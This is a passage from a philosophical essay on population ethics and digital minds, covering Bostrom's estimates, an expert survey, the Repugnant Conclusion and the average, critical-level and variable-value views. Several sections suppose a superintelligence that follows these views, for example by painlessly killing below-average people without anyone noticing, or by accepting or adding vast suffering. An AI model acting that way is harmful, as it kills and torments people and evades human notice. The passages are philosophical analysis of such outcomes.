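Astronomers can measure the number of stars and their energy output, and Landauer's limit follows from well-established physics. The computers that would surround a star are an engineering proposal, and estimates of how much computation a human-like mind needs are closer to guesses. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. It calls this a "standard handwavy estimate" and says that 100 operations per second probably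 could not simulate a synapse faithfully. One expert in Caviola and Saad's survey suggested 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human-like mind.

Even if a mind needed a thousand times more computation than Bostrom supposed, the supercluster could still hold 10³⁵ of them. But if computation cannot produce sentience, no digital minds would be capable of welfare, and only the estimate for biological minds would apply.

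Caviola and Saad report an argument for digital minds in which an engineer gradually replaces a brain's neurons with artificial parts that do the same job. If experience depended on biology, it would have to fade or vanish during the process while the person's thinking carried on as before, which seems implausible. The biological view is one reason to doubt that digital minds are possible. Another is that the correct theory of consciousness may be one nobody has thought of yet, and it might rule digital minds out.

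The replacement argument is strongest for digital minds that work like human brains. It is weaker for the stripped-down, permanently blissful minds that would be the best super-beneficiaries, because replacing neurons with equivalents would not produce them. Designers may therefore face a trade-off, since changes that make a mind happier than a human and able to run on fewer resources could also weaken the evidence that it feels anything. Bostrom's estimates avoid this problem by assuming human-like minds, but they still depend on computation being enough for sentience.

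### Forecasts for this century

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers and other academics. They asked only about computer systems that have subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median estimates were a 20% chance that such a system will exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100, and a 73% chance that one will ever exist.

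The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the gap is consistent with the worry that people who study digital minds are more inclined to expect them.

Caviola and Saad then asked how fast the population of digital minds would grow if the first were a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median answer was that their combined welfare capacity would match that of a billion humans within five years and a trillion within ten. One reason is that a company able to train such a system would probably already have enough hardware to run many copies. Some respondents expected far slower growth. Excluding those who answered "never", the mean time to match a billion humans was 89 years.

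Most respondents doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's welfare capacity would contribute much to the total in the first ten years, so they apparently expected the growth to come mainly from the number of minds. They disagreed about whether the welfare of these minds would be positive overall, as Premise 3 requires, but leaned slightly towards thinking it would be.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, forecasts the number of digital minds, not their welfare. He counts systems by outward traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. If one cluster of chips runs a hundred virtual friends for a hundred users, he counts a hundred minds. Based on how many people and companies might want such systems and how many chips will be available to run them, he concludes that there could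 be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though a reasonable range would span several orders of magnitude.

Billions of digital minds would be comparable in number to the human population, and far fewer than 10³⁸. Shiller expects demand to be the main limit on the number of such systems, because there will probably be enough computing power for most purposes. A superintelligence trying to create as many minds as possible would not be limited by demand.

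## The argument that more good lives make a better world

The total view implies premises 1 and 2, that a new life worth living makes the world better and that these gains add up without limit. On this view, a population of N individuals has the value

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N = N × average welfare.

On the total view, a population's value is its size multiplied by its average welfare, so a population twice the size with half the average welfare is exactly as good. Most objections to the view are objections to letting a larger population make up for lower average welfare.

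The view also assumes that one world can be better than another overall, not just better for somebody or for some purpose. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson denied this. She thought that whatever is good is good in some particular way, and that people who talk of improving the world as a whole are confused about the word "good". Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, replies that he understands perfectly well the question of whether a billion barely good lives would be better than a million wonderful ones. This will not persuade someone who finds the question meaningless, but most critics of the total view ask it too.

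### Why a new good life might be good

A person who loves being alive has something very valuable, and she would not have it if nobody had brought her into existence. It seems natural to conclude that creating her was good. The usual objection is that never existing would not have been worse for her, because there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Huemer compares never existing with death. Someone who dies tonight will have no welfare at all tomorrow, not even a welfare of zero, yet she has a self-interested reason to prefer a good day tomorrow to dying. The comparison is imperfect, since the person facing death already exists and may have plans for the day. But the total view requires only that a world with a person's good life in it is better, not that existence benefits that person.

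Huemer argues that a life at a welfare of 5 is at least as good as no life, and that a life at 10 is better than the same life at 5, so a life at 10 is better than no life. Anyone who thinks that adding a good life leaves the value of the world exactly the same would have to say that the life at 5 and the life at 10 are both exactly as good as no life. The two lives would then be equally good, which contradicts Huemer's second premise. They can avoid this contradiction by saying that existing and not existing cannot be compared, which is a more complicated kind of neutrality.

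Another of Huemer's arguments concerns Jon and Mary, who have two children and are thinking about a third. The child would have a good life, but the parents would be slightly worse off. A friend says it would be better not to have the child, which sounds reasonable. They have her anyway, name her Sally, and everything goes as expected. Twenty years later, at dinner with the whole family, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born. This sounds outrageous, though it is only the earlier advice in the past tense. Huemer thinks the later reaction is right, and that we undervalue Sally beforehand because it is hard to sympathise with someone who does not exist yet. The two reactions do conflict, but it is less clear which one to give up, because Sally's presence at the table could distort our judgement too.

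Nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad to create someone whose life would be miserable. If misery makes the world worse, happiness should make it better, unless there is some reason to treat the two differently. Huemer develops this thought with an argument from Richard Sikora's essay in Sikora and Barry's *Obligations to Future Generations* (1978). Suppose someone can create a million people with a wellbeing of +10 and one person with a wellbeing of −10. Creating them all seems good, or at least not bad. If it were bad, it would also be bad for humanity to continue, because more than one person in a million has an unhappy life. So the happy lives must be able to make up for the unhappy one.

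The same example supports premise 2. Suppose that happy lives can never add more than 10¹² units of value in total, however many there are, while every unhappy life counts in full. If the group of a million and one people is created repeatedly, the unhappy lives will have subtracted 10¹² units after 10¹¹ rounds. Any further round leaves a world worse than an empty one, even though the proportion of happy people has never changed. Parfit called a similar result the "Absurd Conclusion". One could avoid it by also limiting the badness of unhappy lives, but then creating another tormented person would hardly matter in a universe that already had enough of them.

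Huemer argues that the usual reason why good things lose value as they become more common does not apply to the welfare in additional lives. A hundred dollars means more to a poor person than to a millionaire because the millionaire gets less welfare from it. Welfare itself does not bring less welfare as it accumulates. He admits that this is not a proof. Someone who values variety, for example, has a different reason to think that the millionth copy of a happy mind adds less than the first.

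### The loss from extinction

Most people think it would be terrible if humanity died out, partly because of all the good lives that would never happen. This loss does not seem to shrink as history gets longer. If anthropologists discovered that our species was much older than they had thought, we would have no less reason to prevent a nuclear war. Huemer infers that the number of earlier lives does not reduce the value of later ones. He then argues that it should not matter when a life takes place, so adding people elsewhere in space is as good as adding them later in time.

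People may also care about extinction for other reasons. Someone may want music, science or their own community to survive for a million years and not mind whether each generation has one billion people or ten billion. Their concern supports a long future but not a large population. A universe of happy digital minds could make up for the good lives that extinction would prevent, but not for the loss of humanity itself. If that loss is what makes extinction bad, its badness is no evidence for premise 1.

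Huemer also tries to show directly that numbers can make up for a lower level of welfare. He imagines four worlds.

1. One person has a welfare of 20 for five minutes.
2. One person, Sue, has a welfare of 10 for ten minutes.
3. Sue has a welfare of 10 for five minutes and then ceases to exist. Her exact double, Mary, appears and has a welfare of 10 for five minutes.
4. Sue and Mary both exist for the same five minutes, each with a welfare of 10.

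Huemer argues that each world is at least as good as the one before it. If so, the last is at least as good as the first, although it has twice as many people at half the welfare. The most doubtful step is from the second world to the third, where Sue loses half her life and a stranger, Mary, gets the time instead. He argues that each five-minute half is equally valuable and that the value of the whole is the sum of the halves. Anyone who thinks Mary's arrival cannot make up for Sue's death will deny that the values add up this way.

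### The Repugnant Conclusion

In 1984, Parfit showed that, by this kind of reasoning, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

This conclusion follows immediately from the total view. A billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 100 billion. If lives barely worth living have a welfare of 1, just over 100 billion of them would be better. If they have a welfare of 0.01, it would take just over ten trillion. The argument below reaches the same conclusion without assuming the total view. It follows Huemer's version of Parfit's argument, with Huemer's population sizes multiplied by a thousand.

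| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 billion | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 billion at 101, and 99 billion more at 1 | 200 billion | about 2 |
| Z | The same 100 billion people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 billion | 3 |

A+ seems better than A because the original billion people are all slightly happier and the other 99 billion have lives they would rather have than not. Z seems better than A+ because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. So Z is better than A, which means that a world of 100 billion people with lives not far above zero welfare is better than a world of a billion people with excellent lives.

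The argument has three premises:

- Benign addition: it is an improvement to make everyone better off and add people with lives worth living.
- Levelling up: if two populations are the same size, one with a higher and more equal total is better.
- Transitivity: if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, Z is better than A.

Huemer calls the second premise "Non-anti-egalitarianism". All three premises concern only the value that comes from welfare, so Z could still be worse than A overall if it had less justice or knowledge.

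Z has more total welfare than the argument needs, because any advantage over A is enough. Suppose Z instead had 34 billion people at 3, for a total of 102 billion. Raising A's billion people to 100.5 and adding 33 billion people at 0.01 gives a total of 100.83 billion. Dividing this equally gives everyone slightly less than 3, and everyone can then be raised to 3. Huemer therefore thinks the argument supports the total view itself and not just its most notorious implication.

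### The cost of rejecting each premise

Critics of the argument most often reject benign addition. It fails on the average view because average welfare falls from 100 to about 2. It can also fail on the critical-level view. If the critical level is 10, each of the 99 billion newcomers counts as −9, and the value of the population falls from 90 billion to −800 billion.

Both views have implications that many people find worse than the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view implies that adding a million miserable people at −100 to A is better than adding a billion people at 1, because the first lowers the average to about 99.8 and the second lowers it to 50.5. The critical-level view, with a level of 10, implies that a population of 113 million people at 1, all with lives worth living, is worse than a population of one million people in torment at −1,000.

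The original billion people exist in both outcomes and are better off in A+, so ignoring people who would exist in only one outcome does not remove the reason to accept the first step. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who is neutral about creating happy people, therefore has a reason to accept it. As Huemer interprets him, he must give up transitivity.

The second premise sounds harmless because hardly anyone thinks that equality makes things worse. But someone could welcome equality and still object to the step from A+ to Z, in which a billion people each lose 98 units so that 99 billion others can each gain 2. They could think it wrong to impose enormous losses for the sake of tiny gains. This objection is harder to sustain if the same change happens gradually. We could match each person at 101 with 99 people at 1, take just under one unit from the better-off person to raise one of the others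 from 1 to 3, and repeat this for the other 98. Few people would object to any one of these transfers, since each takes less than a unit from someone well off and gives two units to someone much worse off, but after the last transfer everyone is at 3.

Parfit preferred to say that a change that destroys one of the best things in life is for the worse, even if it brings a large net benefit, because no quantity of lesser goods can make up for the loss. For example, A+ might still have Mozart's music, while Z has only muzak. But it is hard to find where the great loss happens, because Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, other composers are only slightly worse than Haydn, and so on down to the muzak. The view could also make it more important for a few people to hear Mozart than for millions to have food and medicine, which even Parfit sometimes thought was crazy.

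Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin reject transitivity. They can say that A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. Someone with these preferences who started with A would pay a little to exchange it for A+, a little more to exchange A+ for Z, and more again to get back to A, ending up with what they had at the start but less money. A few philosophers reply that it is not always rational to choose the better option, so the person could refuse to trade.

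Huemer's second argument for transitivity does not depend on choices. Suppose P, Q, R and S are unrelated things, and P is better than Q, Q is better than R, R is better than S, and S is better than P. Then P and R together must be better than Q and S together, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But Q and S together must also be better than P and R together, because Q is better than R and S is better than P. To avoid this contradiction, someone who rejects transitivity must deny that two unrelated improvements make a combination better.

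Some populations might also be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Arrhenius and Stefánsson criticise a proposal of this kind by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They argue that if the proposal gives enough weight to the badness of inequality, it implies that one population need not be worse than another of the same size, even if everyone in the second is better off than anyone in the first.

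Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can satisfy every condition in certain sets of plausible conditions like these. *Puzzles for Everyone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that nobody can refute a view of population ethics just by pointing to one of its unwelcome implications, because the alternatives have unwelcome implications too. The critic has to show that some other view is less bad. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the Repugnant Conclusion alone refutes the total view, but it does not make that conclusion any easier to believe.

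### Hendrycks's hundred trillion AIs

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives an AI version of the Repugnant Conclusion. In one world, a billion humans have joyful and deeply fulfilled lives. In the other, a hundred trillion AIs have just enough minor comforts to prefer being on to being off. Hendrycks says that the AIs have more total happiness, and that utilitarianism therefore seems to require us to trade our civilisation for theirs.

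The AIs outnumber the humans by 100,000 to one, so their total welfare is larger only if each has more than a hundred-thousandth of a human's welfare. If each human's welfare is 100, each AI's must be above 0.001. Suppose we estimate it at 0.002, which would give the AIs twice the humans' total. Nobody can judge the welfare of an unfamiliar mind to within 0.004. If we have placed the threshold for a life worth living too low by that much, the AIs' lives are really at −0.002, and the AI world is far worse than having no AIs at all.

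The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* raises a different objection, that the Repugnant Conclusion compares two worlds but does not cover turning one into the other. This is an effective reply to anyone who concludes directly from one world being better that it should replace the other. But a utilitarian who also accepts premise 4 would have to make the change if these were the only two options and the AI world had more welfare even after subtracting the harm of the transition.

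Hendrycks avoids the conclusion by weighting each being's welfare by its connection to an existing person or community. By this measure, adding a vast number of barely happy strangers to a flourishing society is a loss, because some of the weight shifts from happier people to the strangers. The blog post points out that he must then reject benign addition, since his view can count an act as a change for the worse even if it makes every existing person better off and creates only lives worth living.

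### Reasons to accept the conclusion

Some philosophers accept that Z is better than A. Huemer thinks several biases make us recoil from this conclusion. One is that people may ask which world they would rather live in, which ignores how many others would live there. Another is that very large numbers feel much the same, so a billion years of pleasure feels hardly more exciting than a million. We are also bad at seeing how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if it could be folded in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet.

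These biases are real, but the example doesn't need large numbers. It can start with one person at 100. The first step raises her to 101 and adds 99 people at 1, and the second brings everyone to 3. The same premises imply that a hundred people at 3 are better than one person at 100. Anyone can imagine a hundred people, so if this still seems wrong, large numbers cannot be the reason.

A better explanation may be that we cannot picture a life at 3. Huemer notes that it is easy to mistake a life slightly below zero for one slightly above it. When people imagine a life of muzak and potatoes, they may be imagining one tedious enough to be bad. Torbjörn Tännsjö, another defender of the conclusion, suggests that even privileged people in rich countries usually have lives that are only barely worth living. If he is right, Z is a much larger population living about as well as those people do, and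 there is nothing repugnant about it. Huemer remarks that some people find Tännsjö's claim much more plausible than others do. The claim also has the bleak implication that many ordinary lives are close to not being worth living.

Tännsjö also proposes a different test. You choose between the certainty of living in Z and a small chance of living in A, where you otherwise cease to exist, rather than simply choosing which world you would prefer to live in. With the numbers in the table, the choice is between a guaranteed life at 3 and a one per cent chance of a life at 100. This corrects for the first bias because it accounts for the people for whom A has no room. But it also treats never being born as a bad result in a lottery, which critics of the total view deny.

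Rejecting the total view may not be enough to escape the Repugnant Conclusion. Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson argue that many rival views have similar implications when people are added to an existing population. Suppose 100 billion people already exist at −10. Adding a billion people at 100 would raise the average to about −8.9, but adding a trillion people at 1 would raise it to zero. The average view therefore prefers the trillion barely good lives to the billion excellent ones. According to *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Hendrycks's theory has the same result. A supporter of the average view could reply that this happens only because the starting population is so badly off, whereas the total view prefers the trillion lives whatever the starting population. That is a real difference, but the average view still allows the Repugnant Conclusion in some cases.

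*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), a joint statement by Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, has 29 signatories, including Spears, Budolfson and Tännsjö. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that other features of a theory matter and may prove decisive. As a group, they do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they have different reasons for thinking that a theory need not avoid the conclusion. Some think the arguments for it are sound, while others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for anyone to assess the conclusion.

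The statement also reports that Parfit changed his mind late in his career. In 2017 he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because an implausible conclusion is not enough reason to reject a strong argument.

One reason Zuber and colleagues give is that the enormous population in the Repugnant Conclusion may never be possible, in which case a theory could imply the conclusion without ever leading to a repugnant choice. This is reasonable for choices between human population policies, but less reassuring for digital minds. If Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simultaneous minds is even roughly right, a superintelligence could create populations far larger than any in these examples.

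### Suffering and barely good lives

The total view has an implication that is even harder to accept, often called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Population A has a billion people at 100, for a total of 100 billion. A second population has a billion people in torment at −100 and 201 billion others at 1, for a total of 101 billion. The total view ranks the second population higher, even though it has a billion terrible lives in place of A's billion excellent ones, and all its other lives are barely worth living.

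The three premises above do not lead to this result. Benign addition never adds anyone whose life is below zero, and levelling up makes a population more equal. A person could accept both, along with transitivity, and still think that no number of good lives makes up for a single life of torment. The total view also needs the assumption that benefits to some people can compensate for the suffering of others, which Sikora's argument supports. The million happy people in his example seem to make up for one person at −10. If they did not, any realistic future for humanity would be worse than an empty world. But a person could accept such compensation for mild unhappiness and large numbers of very happy people without accepting it for torture and muzak.

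Defenders of the total view can reply that we often make similar trades. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but few people want one because it would be inconvenient. Huemer uses this example to argue that small benefits to enough people can outweigh a death. However, drivers share both the danger and the convenience, so a higher limit may be worth the risk for each of them, whereas the billion people in torment get nothing in return.

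A superintelligence could face this choice on an enormous scale. If it ran 10³⁸ minds and one in a million turned out badly, 10³² minds would be miserable. On the total view, each of those lives is a loss, and the machine should prevent the misery wherever it could do so with few resources. But if prevention took more resources than it was worth, a machine following this view would accept the misery as a consequence of running the other minds.

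### What the total view would have a superintelligence do

The Repugnant Conclusion compares two imaginary populations regardless of what else the same resources could support, so it does not imply that anyone should aim for Z. Huemer argues that, for humans, a huge population living on gruel in tiny rooms would probably not produce the highest total welfare, because crowding would lower everyone's welfare long before the population grew that large.

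A simple invented case illustrates this. Suppose a planet can support one billion people at 100, and each additional billion lowers everyone's welfare by 1. If there are n billion people, their total welfare in billions is

V = n(101 − n).

One billion people with 100 units of welfare each have a total of 100 billion, and so do 100 billion people with 1 unit each. The highest total the planet can support is 2,550 billion, which 50 billion people reach with 51 units each. Adding another billion people would then create 50 billion units of welfare but reduce the existing people's total by the same amount, so a machine that followed the total view would stop there.

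Huemer's reassurance is weaker for minds that a machine can design. In the earlier model with 10,000 units of resource, total welfare was highest when each mind's welfare equalled the fixed burden it carried. If that burden were 0.3, the highest total would be about 8,300, from about 27,800 minds at 0.3 each. The same hardware could instead run 400 minds at 4.7 each, for a total of 1,880. In that case, a superintelligence following the total view would choose a vast population of barely good lives.

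The total view does not support the headcount goal, even when it favours vast numbers. A machine with that goal would have no reason to prefer Z to A+, because both contain 100 billion people. It would rank 100 billion people at −3 just as highly.

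## Average welfare and other limits on the value of numbers

On the total view, enough extra lives can make up for any fall in average welfare. On the average view, no number of extra lives can do so. On critical-level views, extra lives can make up for the fall only if they are good enough, and on variable-value views, they make up for less and less as the population grows.

### The average view

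The average view gives a population of N individuals the value

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N.

Few philosophers defend maximising average welfare, but people often use averages to compare populations. India has a larger total income than Norway, but nobody concludes that Indians are richer. Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) points out that economists who compare populations almost always use averages. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, argues that an average is also more informative than a total. A huge total could come from people who are all flourishing or from a vast number whose lives are barely worth living, whereas a high average shows that many people are living very well. This inference is fairly safe for humans, whose welfare presumably varies within limits, but not for digital minds. If one digital mind had a welfare of 100,000 and 999 people had a welfare of zero, the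 average would still be 100.

In the resource model, where 10,000 units are available and a mind with r units has a welfare of √r − 1, average welfare is highest when one mind gets everything and has a welfare of 99. If two minds split the resources equally, each has only about 69.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* makes the more general point that, for any population of very good lives, the average view ranks a single slightly better life higher. On this view, one person at 101 is better than ten billion people at 100.

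### Whose welfare to average

N in the formula could count only those alive now or everyone who ever lives. Suppose a superintelligence averages over those alive now, and three people have welfare levels of 90, 60 and 30. If the person at 30 dies, the average rises from 60 to 75, which leaves the person at 60 below average. If that person dies too, the average rises to 90. A machine that kept killing whoever was below average would stop when only the happiest being was left. Grill notes that killing people usually harms others too, but a superintelligence might be able to do it painlessly and without anyone noticing.

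Averaging lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives removes most of this incentive. Suppose the three numbers are lifetime welfare, and the third person would have 20 instead of 30 if she died today. The average includes her life either way, so her death lowers it from 60 to about 56.7. The main exception is someone whose remaining years would be bad for her. Grill thinks it quite intuitive that an early death would be better in that case, though this does not mean anyone should cause it.

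The worry remains, because a death can also change who else will live. If the resources that keep the third person alive could support a new mind with a lifetime welfare of 150, killing her and creating that mind would raise the average from 60 to 80. The machine would also have a reason to stop people from having children whose lives would be good but below average.

### The Egyptology objection

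If a world's value is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, the value of creating someone depends partly on people who died long ago. McMahan (1981) first raised this objection, and Parfit gave it its usual form. Suppose a couple could have a child with a lifetime welfare of 40. If the average for everyone else is 35, the child makes the world better. If archaeologists then discover that the ancient Egyptians lived far better than anyone had thought, and the true average is 45, the same child makes the world worse, even though nothing has changed for the child, the parents or anyone they will ever meet.

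Grill proposes averaging the lifetime welfare of the people born in each year and adding up the yearly averages. The Egyptians then have no effect on the value of a child born today. He counts each life only in its year of birth, because counting it in every year it lasts would again give a reason to welcome early deaths. Under that rejected method, suppose two people are born in the same year and one lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. If the other also lives to 80, with a welfare of 50, the average is 70 in each of 80 years, for a total of 5,600. If the other instead dies at 70 with a welfare of 48, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, and the total rises to 5,730.

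Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that being born in the same year does not make one life relevant to another. On Grill's view, the value of a child born in ancient Mesoamerica depended on the prosperity of Egyptians whom the parents could not have known about. If insects count, parents today might do more good by not having a child in a year when cicadas hatch, because a happy child raises the average more in a smaller group.

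Their most damaging objection is that, on Grill's view, a change that makes everyone worse off can count as an improvement. Suppose Ann and Bob are born in the first year with welfare of 10 and 6, and Cat is born in the second with welfare of 2. The yearly averages are 8 and 2, which sum to 10. Now suppose Bob is born a year later and everyone's welfare is one unit lower. The average is 9 in the first year, when only Ann is born, and 3 in the second, when Bob and Cat are born with 5 and 1, so the sum rises to 12.

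Grill concedes that the value of an existing person's welfare should not depend on how many other people there are, but he finds this dependence more reasonable for future people. If someone sets up a trust fund for a descendant who will be born in 2207, and the population turns out to be twice as large as expected, he thinks the benefit could be worth half as much. He suggests that it matters how well future generations live but not whether there is one more unexceptional life. Tarsney and colleagues answer that averaging does not capture this thought, because it implies that an extra life makes the world better or worse unless it is exactly average, even if the difference is slight.

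The objection is more serious for a superintelligence that could create huge numbers of minds. Insects vastly outnumber people, so if they are sentient, their welfare largely determines the average. Before creating a moderately happy mind, the superintelligence would need to know whether insects feel anything, how well their lives go, and whether sentient beings live in other galaxies.

### Raising the average by adding misery

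The average view can favour adding people with negative welfare over adding people with positive welfare. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. It can follow even when the people with positive welfare would have lives well worth living. If 100 people have a welfare of 100 each, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 98.9, while adding 100 people at 50 lowers it to 75. Even adding three people at 50 would lower the average more than adding the one person at −10 would.

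In this example, adding the miserable life is still worse than adding nobody, but in a bad enough world, adding misery counts as an improvement on the average view. Parfit imagined a hell in which tyrants torture nearly everyone and truthfully promise to torture any children their victims have slightly less. Suppose 1,000 people have a welfare of −100 and could have 1,000 children at −90. The average would rise from −100 to −95, so the average view implies that they should have the children, even though total welfare would fall from −100,000 to −190,000. A superintelligence that could not relieve a great deal of existing suffering could likewise raise the average by creating more minds that suffered slightly less.

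### Critical levels

A critical-level view avoids this result by counting each life according to how far its welfare is above or below a fixed level c:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (w_N − c).

A life between zero and c is worth living, yet on this version it makes the world worse. With the level at 1, the value of the population in the resource model is (10,000/r)(√r − 2), which is highest when r is 16. The machine would build 625 minds with a welfare of 3 each. Higher levels lead to fewer and happier minds:

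| Critical level | Number of minds | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the total view) | 2,500 | 1 |
| 1 | 625 | 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 9 |
| 9 | 25 | 19 |
| 49 | 1 | 99 |

An average-maximising machine might build much the same population. If M people have already lived at an average welfare of a, and the machine adds n minds with a welfare of w, the average becomes a + n(w − a)/(M + n). When M is much larger than n, the denominator barely changes, so the machine should maximise n(w − a), as a critical-level view with its level at a would require. If a million people have lived at an average of 1, adding 625 minds at 3 raises the average more than twelve times as much as adding one mind at 99. Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general version of this result. An average-maximising machine would therefore build the single giant mind only if few others have ever lived.

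Critical-level views limit which lives add value, but not how much value those lives can add in total. A superintelligence that could make minds above the critical level would still have a reason to use every star it could reach. Enough lives just above the level would also be better than any given population of excellent lives. Parfit (2016) considers this much less repugnant than the original conclusion if those lives are "reasonably good", as the philosopher John Broome supposes. A positive level also provides a margin of safety. If the designers slightly misjudge where a life starts to be worth living, a machine that aims well above that point is less likely to fill the universe with lives that are bad for those who live them.

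The main objection is that critical-level views also imply the Sadistic Conclusion, because they count adding enough mildly pleasant lives below the critical level as worse than adding a life in agony. Arrhenius points out a stronger version, that for any population in which everyone has negative welfare, there is a worse one in which everyone has positive welfare. The average view at least avoids the stronger version, since positive welfare levels always average higher than negative ones.

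Defenders can reply that if creating a poor life is a loss, enough such losses must together outweigh any single disaster. They can also point out that people make sacrifices to avoid having children they could not provide for. But those people are usually thinking of hardship for themselves, their other children or the child. They rarely think that a life the child would be glad to have is itself bad.

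Benign addition can fail on these views even when everyone ends up equal. Suppose the critical level is 10 and a hundred people have a welfare of 3, for a value of −700. They have a hundred children, family life raises the parents' welfare to 4, and the children's welfare is also 4. Average and total welfare have risen and everyone is equally well off, but the value has fallen to −1,200.

A different version treats lives between zero and the level as neutral, so adding the mildly pleasant lives is no loss and no worse than adding the agony. But if every such life has a value of exactly zero, raising someone's welfare from 0.2 to 0.8 adds no value. Defenders can avoid this by saying that a world with the extra life is neither better nor worse than a world without it, nor equally good.

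It is also hard to say where the level should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it must be high enough to exclude lives that seem barely worth adding and low enough to include lives that are clearly good. If Tännsjö is right that even privileged people have lives only slightly above zero, almost any level high enough to exclude the barely worthwhile lives will count most human births as losses. The choice also has a large effect on the best population size, which falls from 625 minds to 100 in the resource model when the level rises from 1 to 4.

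### Extra lives that count for less

Someone might care a great deal about the number of people when there are few and hardly at all when there are many. On this kind of view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, Noah had a much stronger obligation to have children after the Flood than anyone has now. The philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced such variable-value views in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng later gave one an exact form. Ng multiplies average welfare by

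f(N) = 1 + k + k² + … + kᴺ⁻¹,

where k is between 0 and 1. The first person adds 1 to f, the second adds k, and each later person adds less than the one before. However large the population becomes, f never reaches 1/(1 − k). If k is 0.9, the limit is 10. Ten people give f a value of about 6.5, and a hundred bring it to almost 10, so after that only the average matters. With this k, the best population in the resource model is eleven minds at about 29 each.

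Ng's view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but not the Sadistic Conclusion. Arrhenius takes k to be 0.9 and starts with one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. For large populations the view behaves like the average view, so the result about Parfit's hell also applies to it.

The philosopher Theodore Sider tried reducing the value of individual lives instead. He listed the people with good lives from best to worst and multiplied their welfare by 1, k, k² and so on. He did the same for people with bad lives, starting with the worst. Because the best-off count most, this formula can favour inequality. If k is 0.5, two people at 10 have a value of 10 + 5 = 15, while one person at 13 and another at 5 have a value of 13 + 2.5 = 15.5, even though their total welfare is lower. Sider rejected the formula because of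 such results.

Sider's formula has an even worse implication for suffering. With k at 0.9, if 100 people are already in torment at −100, adding another at −100 lowers the total value by only about 0.003. Arrhenius credits Krister Bykvist with observing that adding this person along with someone whose life is barely worth living would count as an improvement. A superintelligence following the formula could torture millions more minds while barely lowering the total, as long as enough others were already suffering as badly.

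### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Arrhenius proved in 2000 that fixing one of these problems must cause another. No theory that ranks all possible populations by welfare alone can satisfy six conditions:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
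- No extreme priority: for some number n, adding n excellent lives and one life slightly below zero is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living.
- No Repugnant Conclusion: some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
- No Sadistic Conclusion: adding lives below zero is never better than adding lives above zero.
- No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: an equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

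The list does not include benign addition, the premise that critics of the Repugnant Conclusion most often reject. The proof describes populations that the six conditions rank in a circle. In the example below, a life at 100 is excellent, lives from 1 to 4 are barely worth living, and ten people are enough to satisfy both the third and fourth conditions.

| Population | Members | Why it is at least as good as the next one |
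|---|---|---|
| P | 2,020 people at 2 | It is equal, and Q's average is only 1.98 |
| Q | 20 people at 100 and 2,000 at 1 | R adds a bad life to the same 20 people, while Q adds good ones |
| R | 20 people at 100 and 1 at −1 | Ten more excellent lives make up for one slightly bad life |
| S | 10 people at 100 and 11 at 4 | T adds far more people to the same ten, and they are worse off |
| T | 10 people at 100 and 2,010 at 3 | It is better than P, because everyone is better off |

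The conditions also imply that S is not worse than T. By the fourth condition, ten people at 100 are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4. By the sixth, those 2,020 people are at least as good as T, which is unequal and has a lower average, about 3.5. T consists of the original ten plus 2,010 people at 3, so adding those 2,010 people is no improvement. If S were worse than T, it would also be worse than the ten alone, so adding eleven people at 4 would be bad. By the second condition, adding 2,010 people at 3 would then be at least as bad, which contradicts the assumption that S is worse than T.

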